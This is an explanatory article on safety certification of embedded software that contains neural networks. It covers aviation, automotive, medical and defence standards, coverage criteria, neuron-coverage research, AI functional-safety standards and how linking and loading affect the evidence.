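# Safety assurance of machine learning in embedded aerospace, defence, automotive and medical software

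## What does certifying embedded software involve?

Embedded software does a fixed job inside a machine, such as holding an aircraft's altitude, timing a car's brakes, setting the flow of an infusion pump or steering a missile. Its failures can injure people, so regulators and military customers want evidence that it is safe before the machine enters service. Much of that evidence shows what the engineers specified, which code implements it and which tests exercised that code. Engineers developed these practices for programs that people write line by line, but manufacturers now also want to use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

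In an early, modest case, the US avionics maker Collins Aerospace built a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests a good cruising altitude to the pilot. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes it as a compact neural network that replaces a slower conventional algorithm (Cofer works for Collins). The company wanted to try out the approval process. Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer quoted in Evans's *Certifying the Future* (2025), put the work with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at more than a year. A cruise-altitude adviser is simple enough to follow through certification from start to finish, first as ordinary code.

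### From hazard to loaded program

Safety engineers start with the aircraft, listing the ways the adviser could fail (no advice, wrong advice, advice stuck at an old value) and working out what each failure would do to the flight. Poor altitude advice wastes fuel, and the pilot can ignore it, so the effect is minor. If the output went straight to the autopilot, the same error could be classed as much more severe, even with identical code.

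The severity of the worst failure determines the assurance level, which is how much rigour the standard requires. Aviation has five design assurance levels (DAL): A for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety. The Collins function is DAL D. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E.

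The next step is to write the requirements. A high-level requirement for the adviser might be: "Use mass, wind and air temperature to recommend the flight level with the lowest fuel burn, and never recommend one above the certified ceiling." Designers break this into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from directly. These specify the formula, the units and the response to a missing temperature reading. Programmers then write the source code, following rules that keep it simple enough to analyse.

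At each step the developer documents links between every requirement and the design, code and tests that fulfil it. This traceability exposes requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Level D omits much of the middle of this chain, which matters a good deal for neural networks. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that the Level D objectives include high-level requirements, a software architecture and a program loaded in the target computer, but not low-level requirements or source code.

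A compiler turns each source file into object code, the processor's own instructions. A linker joins the pieces into an executable program and assigns each one a place in memory. Technicians then load the executable into the target computer, the unit that will fly. For software that operators can load in the field, the FAA advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls for protection against corrupted or partial loading and a way to verify the loaded software's part number. It also calls for a mechanism that prevents the loading function from turning on accidentally in flight.

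Testers derive their cases from the requirements, run them, and check the results against the requirements. Some cases simulate ordinary flights, while others give the adviser an impossible mass or simulate a failed sensor. Tests on the target computer matter because a program that works on a developer's desktop can still fail through a compiler error, a hardware difference or a missed deadline.

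Verification takes place throughout development. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes a life cycle in which verification accompanies requirements, design, coding and integration, as do configuration management (control over versions), quality assurance and contact with the certification authority.

### How thoroughly the tests exercise the code

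Software can pass every requirements-based test even if those tests never run some of its code. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests ran. Code that no test has reached can point to a missing test, a missing requirement, or leftover code that should not be there. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measurement of requirements-based tests, and that a developer who finds a gap should go back to the requirements. Writing a test from the code itself is seldom the right fix, because such a test tends to treat whatever the code does as correct.

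Suppose the adviser must withhold its recommendation if the temperature reading is missing (condition A) or the mass is out of range (condition B). The whole expression "A or B" is a decision. DO-178C uses the three coverage criteria in the table below, and each adds a test to the one above it.

| Criterion | What the tests must do | Tests that suffice for "if A or B, withhold" | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
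| Statement coverage | Run every executable statement at least once | A true, B false | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | The test above, plus both false | A, B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Show that each condition affects the decision independently | Both tests above, plus A false, B true | A |

If the programmer forgot B and wrote only "if A, withhold", the first two tests would still pass. The third would expose the mistake, because the faulty program would still give advice when the mass is nonsensical. Level D has no structural coverage objective, so its tests need only cover the high-level requirements.

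MC/DC is a compromise, since testing every combination of *n* inputs takes $2^n$ tests, whereas MC/DC generally needs at least $n+1$. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of 20,256 logical expressions in five level A avionics units, 16,491 had a single condition but two had 36 or more. With 36 independent inputs, exhaustive testing at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

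Tests that cover all the source code can still miss some of the object code, because a compiler can turn one line into several instructions, some with branches of their own. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests reaching every source statement may reach 75% or less of the object-code statements in logic-heavy programs. At level A the developer must therefore separately verify any object code that does not trace to the source. All three coverage criteria are designed to expose mistakes in branching logic, so they reveal little about a neural network, whose code has few branches.

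### Why the program is fixed before delivery

The evidence applies to one specific program on one kind of computer, so developers of safety-critical software settle as much as they can before delivery.

A program that requests memory as it runs may find none left, or may wait an unpredictable time while the system looks for a free block. Engineers usually reserve all the memory in advance, so that they know the whole layout and can check that it fits. MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for the C language, bars memory allocation during operation unless the developer justifies a deviation.

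If the adviser has 50 milliseconds in each cycle, engineers also need its worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the code can take on its hardware. The bound is easier to find when engineers know the code's branches, loops and memory accesses beforehand.

The file in the aircraft must also be the same one that the testers examined, and a part number with an integrity check confirms the match. When a developer modifies approved software, the FAA's circular calls for a change impact analysis. This analysis identifies what the change could affect and what verification the developer must repeat.

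Most programs also use libraries, ready-made collections of code for tasks such as matrix arithmetic. Static linking combines a program and its libraries into one executable file before delivery. The linker determines which library code is included and where it is placed, so the test team and the customer use the same file.

Dynamic loading keeps some library code in separate files until the operating system or the program itself loads it, either at start-up or while the program runs. Part of the memory layout, and sometimes the library version, is not fixed until then, so the evidence also has to cover the loading step.

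### Five standards and their levels

DO-178C covers software in airborne systems and equipment. ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, including software, in production road vehicles. IEC 62304 defines life-cycle processes for medical device software. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), gives military programmes a general method for identifying, classifying and mitigating hazards. IEC 61508 is the cross-industry base standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems.

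| Standard | Levels, from least to most demanding | What mainly decides the level |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | DAL E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the failure's effect on the aircraft and the people aboard |
| ISO 26262 | QM (ordinary quality management), then ASIL A, B, C, D | Severity, exposure to the situation, and how well people can control it |
| IEC 62304 | Class A, B, C | Severity of the injury that a software failure could cause |
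| MIL-STD-882E | Software criticality index 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Severity of the mishap and the degree of control the software has |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How much risk reduction the safety function must provide |

These levels are not equivalent across sectors. The letters run in opposite directions, with D near the bottom of the aviation scale and at the top of the automotive one. The criteria for assigning levels also differ. A car function can get a lower ASIL because the dangerous situation is rare or most drivers could recover from the failure. When choosing a class under IEC 62304, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail. The Johner Institute, a German medical-device consultancy, complains that manufacturers often misread this rule.

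Engineers sometimes use standards from other sectors. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using ISO 26262, the car standard, on military projects, partly because MIL-STD-882E, the military standard, gives little detail on what to do at each level of risk. Using a standard from another sector requires a new hazard analysis, because there is no set conversion between automotive levels such as ASIL D and aviation levels such as DAL A.

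At least four of the five are under revision or review, though manufacturers work to the existing editions for now. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists the third edition of IEC 61508 for early 2027, and the Johner Institute thinks the second edition of IEC 62304 may not appear until 2029. ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. Slides from a 2024 event of the NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe a review of gaps in MIL-STD-882E, to be followed by revision F if the responsible bodies approve it.

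### Approving a product and following a standard

An authority certifies a product, such as an aircraft, while DO-178C describes how to develop and verify the software inside it. People often blur the two by calling software "DO-178C certified".

According to the FAA notice *N 8110.120*, the applicant for a large passenger aeroplane shows that it complies with the design regulations, and the FAA examines that demonstration and makes its own finding. One of those regulations, 14 CFR 25.1309, limits how likely a dangerous system failure may be. Following DO-178C is one way to show compliance for the software. The FAA's circular describes it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means", although an applicant who uses the means in the circular must follow the circular in all applicable respects.

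The same gap exists for medical devices and in general industry. The US Food and Drug Administration recognises the current edition of IEC 62304, but IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) points out that the standard's scope excludes validation and final release of the device. A manufacturer can follow every process in it and still lack evidence that the device works for patients. In general industry, independent assessors examine components against IEC 61508, and Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes that people sometimes call this safety certification. Buying a library with such a certificate may save work, but the buyer still has to show that the finished product is safe.

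If a technology fits a standard badly, the applicant has to agree on other evidence with the authority. Collins did this through an issue paper, a document that records the means of compliance for a particular project. Another option is an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the adviser, the top claim might be that wrong advice cannot endanger the flight. Narrower claims would support it (the pilot can recognise bad advice, the adviser cannot disturb other software), each with its own tests or analyses.

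In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues try this kind of argument on an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. Developers must state why their evidence supports the claim, which a list of objectives leaves implicit. Reviewers must also use more judgement, because a well-structured argument can rest on a false premise.

### What a neural network adds to the program

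A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a further number called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. For a whole layer with inputs $x$, weights $W$ and biases $b$, the output is

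$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

For example, suppose a node has two inputs, a scaled fuel load of 0.5 and a scaled air temperature of 0.8, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.4. The sum is 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2, which ReLU changes to 0. If the fuel load is 0.9 instead, the sum is 0.6, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The next layer takes these outputs as inputs, and the last layer gives the answer, often without a ReLU. Without non-linear steps such as ReLU, the layers together would equal a single weighted sum plus a constant, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships.

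Even a small network with five inputs, three intermediate layers of 50 nodes each and a single output has 5,451 weights and biases. Engineers don't choose these individually; during training, an algorithm adjusts them to reduce the error on a set of examples. For the adviser, these examples could be flight conditions paired with the altitudes that the slower algorithm recommends. Developers keep other examples back to test the trained network. The network then computes answers for new inputs, a step called inference, which is normally the only one that happens on the aircraft.

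The network also needs conventional code to scale the sensor readings and turn the output into a flight level. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) treats the network and this supporting code as one unit, called a machine learning component. Developers can translate the network into source code and compile it with the rest of the software. They can also store it as a file and run it with an inference engine, which is general-purpose software for executing models.

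A frozen model keeps the same weights after approval until someone installs a new version. An adaptive model keeps changing its weights in service, so its behaviour can drift from what the testers saw. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's roadmap for AI separates "learned" from "learning" systems and limits the first approvals to learned systems. Ford describes the Collins approach as "Same input, same output every time." For that to hold, the code, the compiler settings and the processor's arithmetic must stay fixed along with the weights.

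## Which assumptions of the standards does a trained model break?

The cruise-altitude adviser contains both the code that executes a neural network and the function that the network learned. The executing code is ordinary software that loops over the nodes, multiplies, adds and applies ReLU. An engineer can write a complete requirement for it, which is to compute ReLU(*Wx* + *b*) from the stored weights within stated limits on rounding error and execution time. Reviewers can trace each line of code to that requirement, and testers can check the results against hand calculations. A developer could show that this code complies with DO-178C at any level.

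The learned function relates flight conditions to recommended altitudes and depends on the weights. A reviewer could read all 5,451 weights and biases of a small network and still not know whether its recommendations are good.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) is an early study of how machine learning affects a car safety standard. It reviews the ten parts of the standard's first edition and identifies five areas where machine learning needs different treatment: hazards, faults, the use of training sets, the level of the design at which engineers use machine learning, and the software techniques that the standard lists. It finds failure analysis less of a problem, because a faulty network, like most faulty programs, fails by producing a wrong output for some input.

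A statement of concerns about AI in aviation followed in 2021, from a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. SAE published it on 30 April as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988), and EUROCAE published it in May as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022). EUROCAE describes it as a gap analysis of how and why the existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its conclusion more mildly, saying that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own.

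### Requirements that fully specify behaviour

DO-178C and ISO 26262 assume that engineers can write down what a component must do and then check each later step against that specification. For a trained model, the training set replaces much of the written specification. Salay and colleagues object that a training set is necessarily incomplete. They also argue that training isn't verification, because it fits the model to the examples by construction and doesn't show how the model will behave on other inputs.

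How badly the assumption fails depends on the function. For the cruise adviser, a slower algorithm gives a reference answer for any combination of mass, wind and temperature. Nobody has such an algorithm for recognising a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues suspect that functions like this are impossible to specify completely, because rules capture human categories only partly and people also need examples. Developers can still write partial requirements, for example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, and use them to filter out false detections.

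They recommend relaxing the standard's requirement for a complete specification only for functions like this one, and suggest that the standard could require conventional programming wherever a full specification exists. That rule would probably exclude the cruise adviser, which Collins turned into a neural network to save computation.

A requirement on a perception network is usually stated as a success rate. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) describes a hypothetical network that finds airport signs in camera images. Some of its requirements are conventional, such as processing an image within 100 milliseconds. The accuracy requirement is that the network correctly detect more than 95% of the signs in a dataset. A network that misses one sign in 25 meets this requirement, even if every sign it misses is a red one carrying a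 mandatory instruction. To supply the detail that the success rate leaves out, the paper treats the training set as the requirements for the model and reviews it for accuracy and consistency.

### Traceability and readable design

A reviewer can point to the line of code that stops the conventional adviser from recommending an altitude above the certified ceiling, but in the network that limit, if it holds, depends on the combined effect of many weights. Reviewers therefore can't use traceability in the usual way inside a network, because no separate lines of code produce an unwanted behaviour.

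A change impact analysis depends on knowing which parts of the software a change affects. Retraining may change every weight in a model, so the developer has little basis for reusing evidence about the earlier version. Salay and colleagues also note that training can give a different result even on the same data, and that two networks that behave alike may have very different internal structures.

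The loss of a readable design also rules out many ordinary software practices. ISO 26262's software part listed 75 techniques, 34 of which concern individual software units. Salay and colleagues sorted these 34 by whether they work for a machine learning component:

- Some carry over unchanged, mostly because they ignore how the component works inside. Testing at boundary values is one. Fault injection also carries over, since testers can break a network's connections or change its weights at random.
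- Others need adapting. In a walk-through, colleagues step through a design together, which they can't do directly with a table of weights.
- About 40% don't apply at all. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained model.

Most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over belonged to the lower ASILs, so the standard fits machine learning least well at the higher ASILs, where it is most demanding. These figures reflect three researchers' judgement of an edition that ISO replaced in 2018, and they assume that engineers use machine learning only inside individual units. A network that goes directly from camera image to steering command would fit the standard even less well, because it has no separate lane-detection and path-planning components for assessors to examine. Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging that design. They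 also proposed that the standard state the intent of each technique, so that developers could meet it by other means.

### Full coverage from one test

Structural coverage fails in a different way, because a developer can achieve it in full and learn almost nothing about the network. This C code computes one ReLU layer with `n` nodes and `m` inputs:

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    float sum = b[i];
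    for (int j = 0; j < m; j++)
        sum += W[i][j] * x[j];
    if (sum > 0.0f)
        y[i] = sum;
    else
        y[i] = 0.0f;
}
```

For example, a layer might have two nodes and two inputs, a scaled fuel load *f* and a scaled temperature *t*, both between 0 and 1. Node 1 is the node from the earlier example, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.4. Node 2 has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5. For *f* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.8, the sums are −0.2 and 0.8, so the layer's outputs are 0 and 0.8.

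That single input runs every statement. The `if` is false for node 1 and true for node 2, and each loop condition is true until the loop ends and then false, so statement and decision coverage are complete. (If both nodes had fallen on the same side of zero, a second input would have been necessary.) MC/DC requires no further tests, because every decision here has a single condition, and the condition's independent effect is shown once the decision has come out both ways. One test therefore meets the coverage criteria for level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise note that a single test case can give 100% coverage for networks in general.

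Now suppose that the first weight is wrong, −2 instead of 2. Node 1's sum becomes −2.2, ReLU turns that into 0, and the outputs are still 0 and 0.8, so the test passes with full coverage. The mistake shows only on other inputs, such as *f* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8, where node 1 should give 0.6 but gives 0.

The test missed it because the layer computes a different formula for each combination of active and inactive nodes, which researchers call an activation pattern:

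| Example input (*f*, *t*) | Node 1 | Node 2 | Formula for the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.8 | inactive | active | 0 and *f* + *t* − 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.8 | active | active | 2*f* − *t* − 0.4 and *f* + *t* − 0.5 |
| 0.3, 0 | active | inactive | 2*f* − *t* − 0.4 and 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | inactive | inactive | 0 and 0 |

An ordinary program would probably handle these four cases in four branches of its source code, and a coverage tool would report the three that the test missed. In the network, all four cases pass through the same `if`.

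With *n* ReLU nodes there can be up to $2^n$ patterns. Three layers of 50 nodes have 150, which gives a ceiling of about $1.4 \times 10^{45}$. The real number is much lower when a network has few inputs. With five inputs, geometry limits the first layer of 50 nodes to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{50}{k} = 2{,}369{,}936$$

patterns, though the later layers can divide these further. That is still a lot of distinct formulas for one covered `if`.

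### Coverage measures for networks

Researchers have tried to repair this by measuring coverage over the network's nodes instead of its code. Pei and colleagues proposed the first such measure, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of nodes whose output exceeds a threshold *θ* for at least one test input. For a test set *T* and a set of nodes *N*,

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : f(n,x) > \theta \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}$$

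where *f*(*n*, *x*) is the output of node *n* for input *x*. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats this as the counterpart of statement coverage.

With a threshold of zero, the single test of the two-node layer scores 50%, because only node 2 was active. This score would help a tester find the wrong weight. With −2 in place of 2, no input between 0 and 1 can activate node 1, and a tester who tried to raise the score would discover this. But in the correct layer, the two inputs (0.5, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.8) are enough to score 100%, even though they leave two of the four patterns untested.

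Full neuron coverage is at least harder to reach than full code coverage. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, achieved only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% neuron coverage in three networks. Later measures are finer. K-multisection coverage, as defined in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divides the range of values that each node took in training into *k* sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC. For pairs of nodes in neighbouring layers, its Sign-Sign criterion requires tests in which a change in the earlier node's sign independently changes the later node's sign. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) calls measures of this kind the state of the art in structural coverage.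 *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that reports neuron coverage, its main variants and an MC/DC criterion, and applies these measures to four image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for guiding an aircraft on the ground.

A measure that is hard to satisfy may still have nothing to do with faults, and several groups have checked whether these do. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises some of their results:

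- One group, working with natural inputs (ones that nobody had altered to fool the network), found no correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of its inputs that the network misclassified.
- Dong and colleagues, in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), found that a model with high coverage is not necessarily robust, and vice versa. Models that reached higher coverage after retraining had not necessarily become more robust either. The coverage measures did correlate with each other.
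- Harel-Canada and colleagues found fewer test inputs when their search took neuron coverage into account, so trying to raise coverage may even do harm.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested whether seven coverage criteria correlate with the number of faults a test set finds. Across 210 configurations (six combinations of model and dataset, seven criteria, five test-set sizes), coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection. Nearly all of this evidence comes from image networks, so it is weaker for a network with five numerical inputs, but it still gives an authority no reason to accept neuron coverage in place of MC/DC.

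*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) objects that high neuron coverage implies only that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned. If the training images contained no pedestrians in wheelchairs, the network may have no feature for them, and a test set with the same omission can score very well, even on a better metric.

Node coverage also fits poorly with the purpose of coverage in DO-178C, where a gap sends the developer back to the requirements. A node that tests leave inactive usually has no corresponding requirement.

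### What the standards bodies did next

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a follow-up to the ISO 26262 analysis, adapted each requirement in the standard's software part and added new ones where it found gaps. ISO later published a separate document on AI for the car sector, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). In aviation, the committee that produced the statement of concerns set out to write a new standard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed objectives for "learning assurance", meaning planned activities to find and correct errors in data and training, while the FAA chose to learn from individual projects.

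The broadest attempt to sort out which old methods still work is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It classifies AI by what it is used for and by how far existing functional-safety methods can deal with it. The usage levels are:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Can the function make automated decisions? |
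|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-relevant system in operation | Yes |
| A2 | Part of that system, for example for diagnostics | No |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system | Yes |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect influence on it | Not a criterion |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no influence | Not a criterion |

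The technology class depends on the methods available. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional-safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no known methods can achieve it. At usage level D, the existing standards apply whatever the class, because the AI cannot affect safety.

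A single component can fall into more than one class. TR 5469 gives the example of a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. The libraries are in Class I because reviewers can examine them systematically, but a deep learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III. One reason is that training data added to reduce one risk can also affect what the model learned about another, so testers can't check each safety measure by itself.

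For an automatic braking function that relies on a pedestrian detector (usage level A1), the requirements depend mainly on whether the detector belongs in Class II or Class III. The table in TR 5469 calls for an "appropriate set of requirements" in Class II, and leaves developers to establish that set from existing risk-reduction concepts and the methods that the report surveys. TR 5469 is therefore more useful for organising a discussion with an assessor than for settling one. *No safe AI standardization in sight at present* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2025) investigates TR 5469 and states its verdict in its title.

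Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply actual requirements in Part 1, with guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. BSI, the British standards body, says the reason for the project is that existing cross-industry standards do not comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems. According to the abstract of the planned German edition of Part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, developers should use Part 1 together with the applicable functional-safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508.

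The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. In late May, *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) still listed all three parts as in progress.

### Judging a frozen network by its behaviour

Some engineers think that this discussion pays too much attention to how a network works inside. In the panel discussion that Evans reported on, Ford, the Collins engineer, said that his company verifies each feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", however it is implemented. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which develops air taxis, made a similar point there, saying that an engineer can tune a filter mathematically or train it on data, and that both are valid ways to implement a function.

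A frozen network on hardware with fixed arithmetic is deterministic, as the standards assume software to be. The same input always gives the same output, so testers can repeat any test, and investigators can reproduce a failure if they have the input. TR 5469 accepts that the algorithm itself is deterministic. Belliardi's slides describe machine learning systems as probabilistic, with outputs that can change even when the inputs stay the same, but that is not true of such a network.

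A deterministic model can still be wrong on inputs that nobody has tested. The layer with the wrong weight is deterministic, and it gives the same wrong answer every time. How much this matters depends on the number of inputs and on whether a reference answer exists. The cruise adviser has few inputs and a slower algorithm to compare it with, so engineers can test it densely. Dmitriev and colleagues' sign detector takes 49,152 input numbers (128 by 128 pixels in three colours), and people have to supply the right answer for each real photograph. Statistical testing and formal proof can reduce the uncertainty about untested inputs, but each relies on its own assumptions.

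Approval of conventional software also depends on more than its behaviour, except at the lower levels. DO-178C adds objectives at levels A to C because a program can pass its tests and still contain something nobody intended.

Dmitriev and colleagues consider three uses of the same sign detector. They assign it DAL D if it only reads signs aloud to the pilot, DAL C if it can brake the aircraft when the pilot ignores a warning, and DAL B or A if it guides an aircraft that taxis itself. They show how a frozen network can meet the DO-178C objectives for DAL D. For the other two uses, they find gaps that a developer would have to fill with other evidence, even though the network is equally deterministic in all three.

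## Does it matter whether code is linked statically or loaded at run time?

Static linking usually makes it easier to show that the software in the aircraft is the software the testers examined, and to keep more of the evidence valid after a later change. It does not affect the quality of the network's answers. DO-178C does not prohibit dynamic linking, and at least one avionics operating system relies on it at Level A.

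### Four ways to install a model

The cruise adviser's network could reach the target computer in any of these ways:

1. Developers write the weights into the source code as constants and link everything into one executable.
2. The executable contains only the code, and reads the weights from a separate data file with its own part number.
3. The operating system joins a general inference engine, stored as a shared library, to the adviser at start-up. The engine then reads a model file that lists the network's layers and weights.
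4. The adviser loads a module containing the model's code and weights while it is running, and can exchange it for another module without a restart.

The table applies the ordinary rules on configuration control and change impact to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the approval covers | What can differ between the tested and the running configuration | What to re-verify after a fix to the inference code |
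|---|---|---|---|
| Code and weights in one executable | One file | Very little, once the integrity check has passed | The executable, as far as the change impact analysis requires |
| Fixed code, separate weights file | The executable, the weights file and the permitted pairing | The pairing: a sound program can run with an outdated weights file | The executable, and the model's accuracy with each weights file still in use |
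| Engine loaded as a shared library at start-up | The executable, library, model file and loader, and the permitted combination of versions | Also the library's version, the folder it came from and the order in which libraries initialise | The library, its interface with each program that uses it, and the accuracy of each model it runs |
| Model code loaded or replaced during operation | Also every permitted module and the replacement procedure | Also the sequence of earlier loads and the state of memory at the moment of replacement | The module, each permitted switch to or from it, and the system's behaviour during the switch |

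Dynamic loading is different from field loading, in which a technician installs a new version after the equipment has left the factory. Any of the four arrangements can be field-loadable, including a single statically linked file. DO-178C's paragraph on field-loadable software covers only installed equipment, usually in an aircraft. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, in *FTP1026 Field Loadable Software (FLS) Outside of Installed Environment* (2020), advises applying that paragraph to every load made away from the production facility, whether through the cockpit, from a laptop on a hangar bench or by wireless. The forum is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, the bodies that publish the standard, and its papers are not official guidance. Under the forum's interpretation, the protections against corrupted and partial loads also apply when a mechanic copies a new weights file onto a spare unit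 in a store room.

### What the loader has to get right

In a statically linked program, the linker fills in the address of every library function before testing begins. A dynamically linked program instead contains the functions' names, called symbols. The loader looks up each name in the available libraries and connects the call to the function it finds. If a function is missing, static linking fails on the developer's workstation, but with dynamic linking the error may only appear on the target.

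A library can be incompatible with the program that calls it even when the function names match. Suppose the adviser passes the engine a data structure containing the number of inputs, followed by the address of the input values, but a new version of the engine expects a scaling factor between the two. The function's name has not changed, so the loader connects the call, and the engine reads the wrong bytes. Eclipse S-CORE's *DR-002-Arch* (2026), a design record from an open-source project for car software, describes the result of such a mismatch as silent data corruption, because the linker cannot detect it. Library developers usually guard against this by putting a version number in the library's name and raising it after every incompatible change. This works only if they notice that a change is incompatible, so *DR-002-Arch* also proposes comparing the old and new binary interfaces automatically.

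The loader also has to find the right file. On Linux-like systems it can search several directories, and environment variables can make it find another library before the intended one. Sourceware, which publishes the manual for the GNU C Library (glibc), advises against using those variables and against storing search paths in program files. Eclipse S-CORE would require a stored search path, restricted to directories that the platform controls. The two recommendations conflict on stored search paths, but both are meant to leave the loader only one possible source for each library.

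Start-up time is rarely a serious obstacle. Eclipse S-CORE estimates that connecting a library takes about 0.5 to 1 millisecond for 500 symbols and 5 to 10 milliseconds for 5,000, depending on the hardware. The timing of the lookups matters more. Many systems use lazy binding, which postpones each lookup until the program first calls the function, so the adviser's first recommendation would take longer than its later ones. An engineer who measured only the later ones would underestimate the worst case. Both S-CORE and the glibc manual recommend eager binding, in which the loader makes all the connections before the application starts. S-CORE estimates that each library call then takes an extra 5 to 20 nanoseconds on the simpler processors used for real-time control, which hardly matters if the adviser calls the engine once per cycle.

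Sharing a library can save a lot of memory. If ten programs each contain a copy of a 5-megabyte library, the copies take up 50 megabytes of storage, while a single shared copy takes up 5. But a program's memory budget then depends partly on a file that its developers may not control.

Libraries often run set-up code as they load. An engine might fill its table of available operations at this point. If libraries depend on each other in a circle, glibc has to initialise one of them first, and Sourceware warns that the choice is arbitrary and can change over time. A program that worked in every test could then call an engine before its table is ready. S-CORE's remedy is for the application to call named initialisation functions in a fixed order.

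Integrity checks have to cover the combination of library versions as well as the individual files, because each file may have a valid checksum even though nobody has tested those versions together. Eclipse S-CORE therefore proposes a manifest that records the version, checksum and build identifier of every library in a validated configuration. A start-up check can compare the loaded libraries with the manifest, which gives nearly the same assurance as a single statically linked file.

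At levels A to C, DO-178C also requires developers to confirm that their tests exercised the data coupling and control coupling between components. Data coupling means that one component depends on data that another can change, as with the input record above. Control coupling means that one component influences what another executes, as when an error code from the engine makes the adviser withhold its advice. Separate libraries with narrow interfaces can make these connections easier to list, but the evidence must still come from the versions that will run together, joined by the loader used in service.

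### The operators that nobody uses

A general inference engine supports many operators, which are the calculations that make up a network, such as matrix multiplication, convolution and pooling. The adviser's network needs only weighted sums and ReLU. The other operators serve no purpose in the aircraft, and DO-178C treats such code in one of two ways.

Dead code results from a development error. It traces to no requirement and can't be executed in any operational configuration, so the developer should remove it. Deactivated code is included on purpose, and the standard's examples include unused library functions. It may stay if the developer shows that it can't run by accident or otherwise cause harm. But deactivated code must also trace to a requirement, and an engine downloaded from the internet seldom comes with requirements written to DO-178C, so calling its unused operators "deactivated"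 isn't enough to justify keeping them.

When an engine interprets a model file, the file determines which operators run. A damaged file, or one meant for another product, could make the engine run convolution code that nobody had tested for the adviser. The argument that this code is deactivated therefore depends partly on the file's contents. It needs an integrity check on the file, and preferably an engine that rejects any operator outside an approved list.

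Leaving the unused operators out is cleaner. A static linker normally includes only the parts of a library that the program refers to, but an interpreting engine often has a table that refers to every operator, so the linker may leave out little until the developer cuts the table down. Operators are harder to leave out of a shared library, which must contain every operator that any program using it needs.

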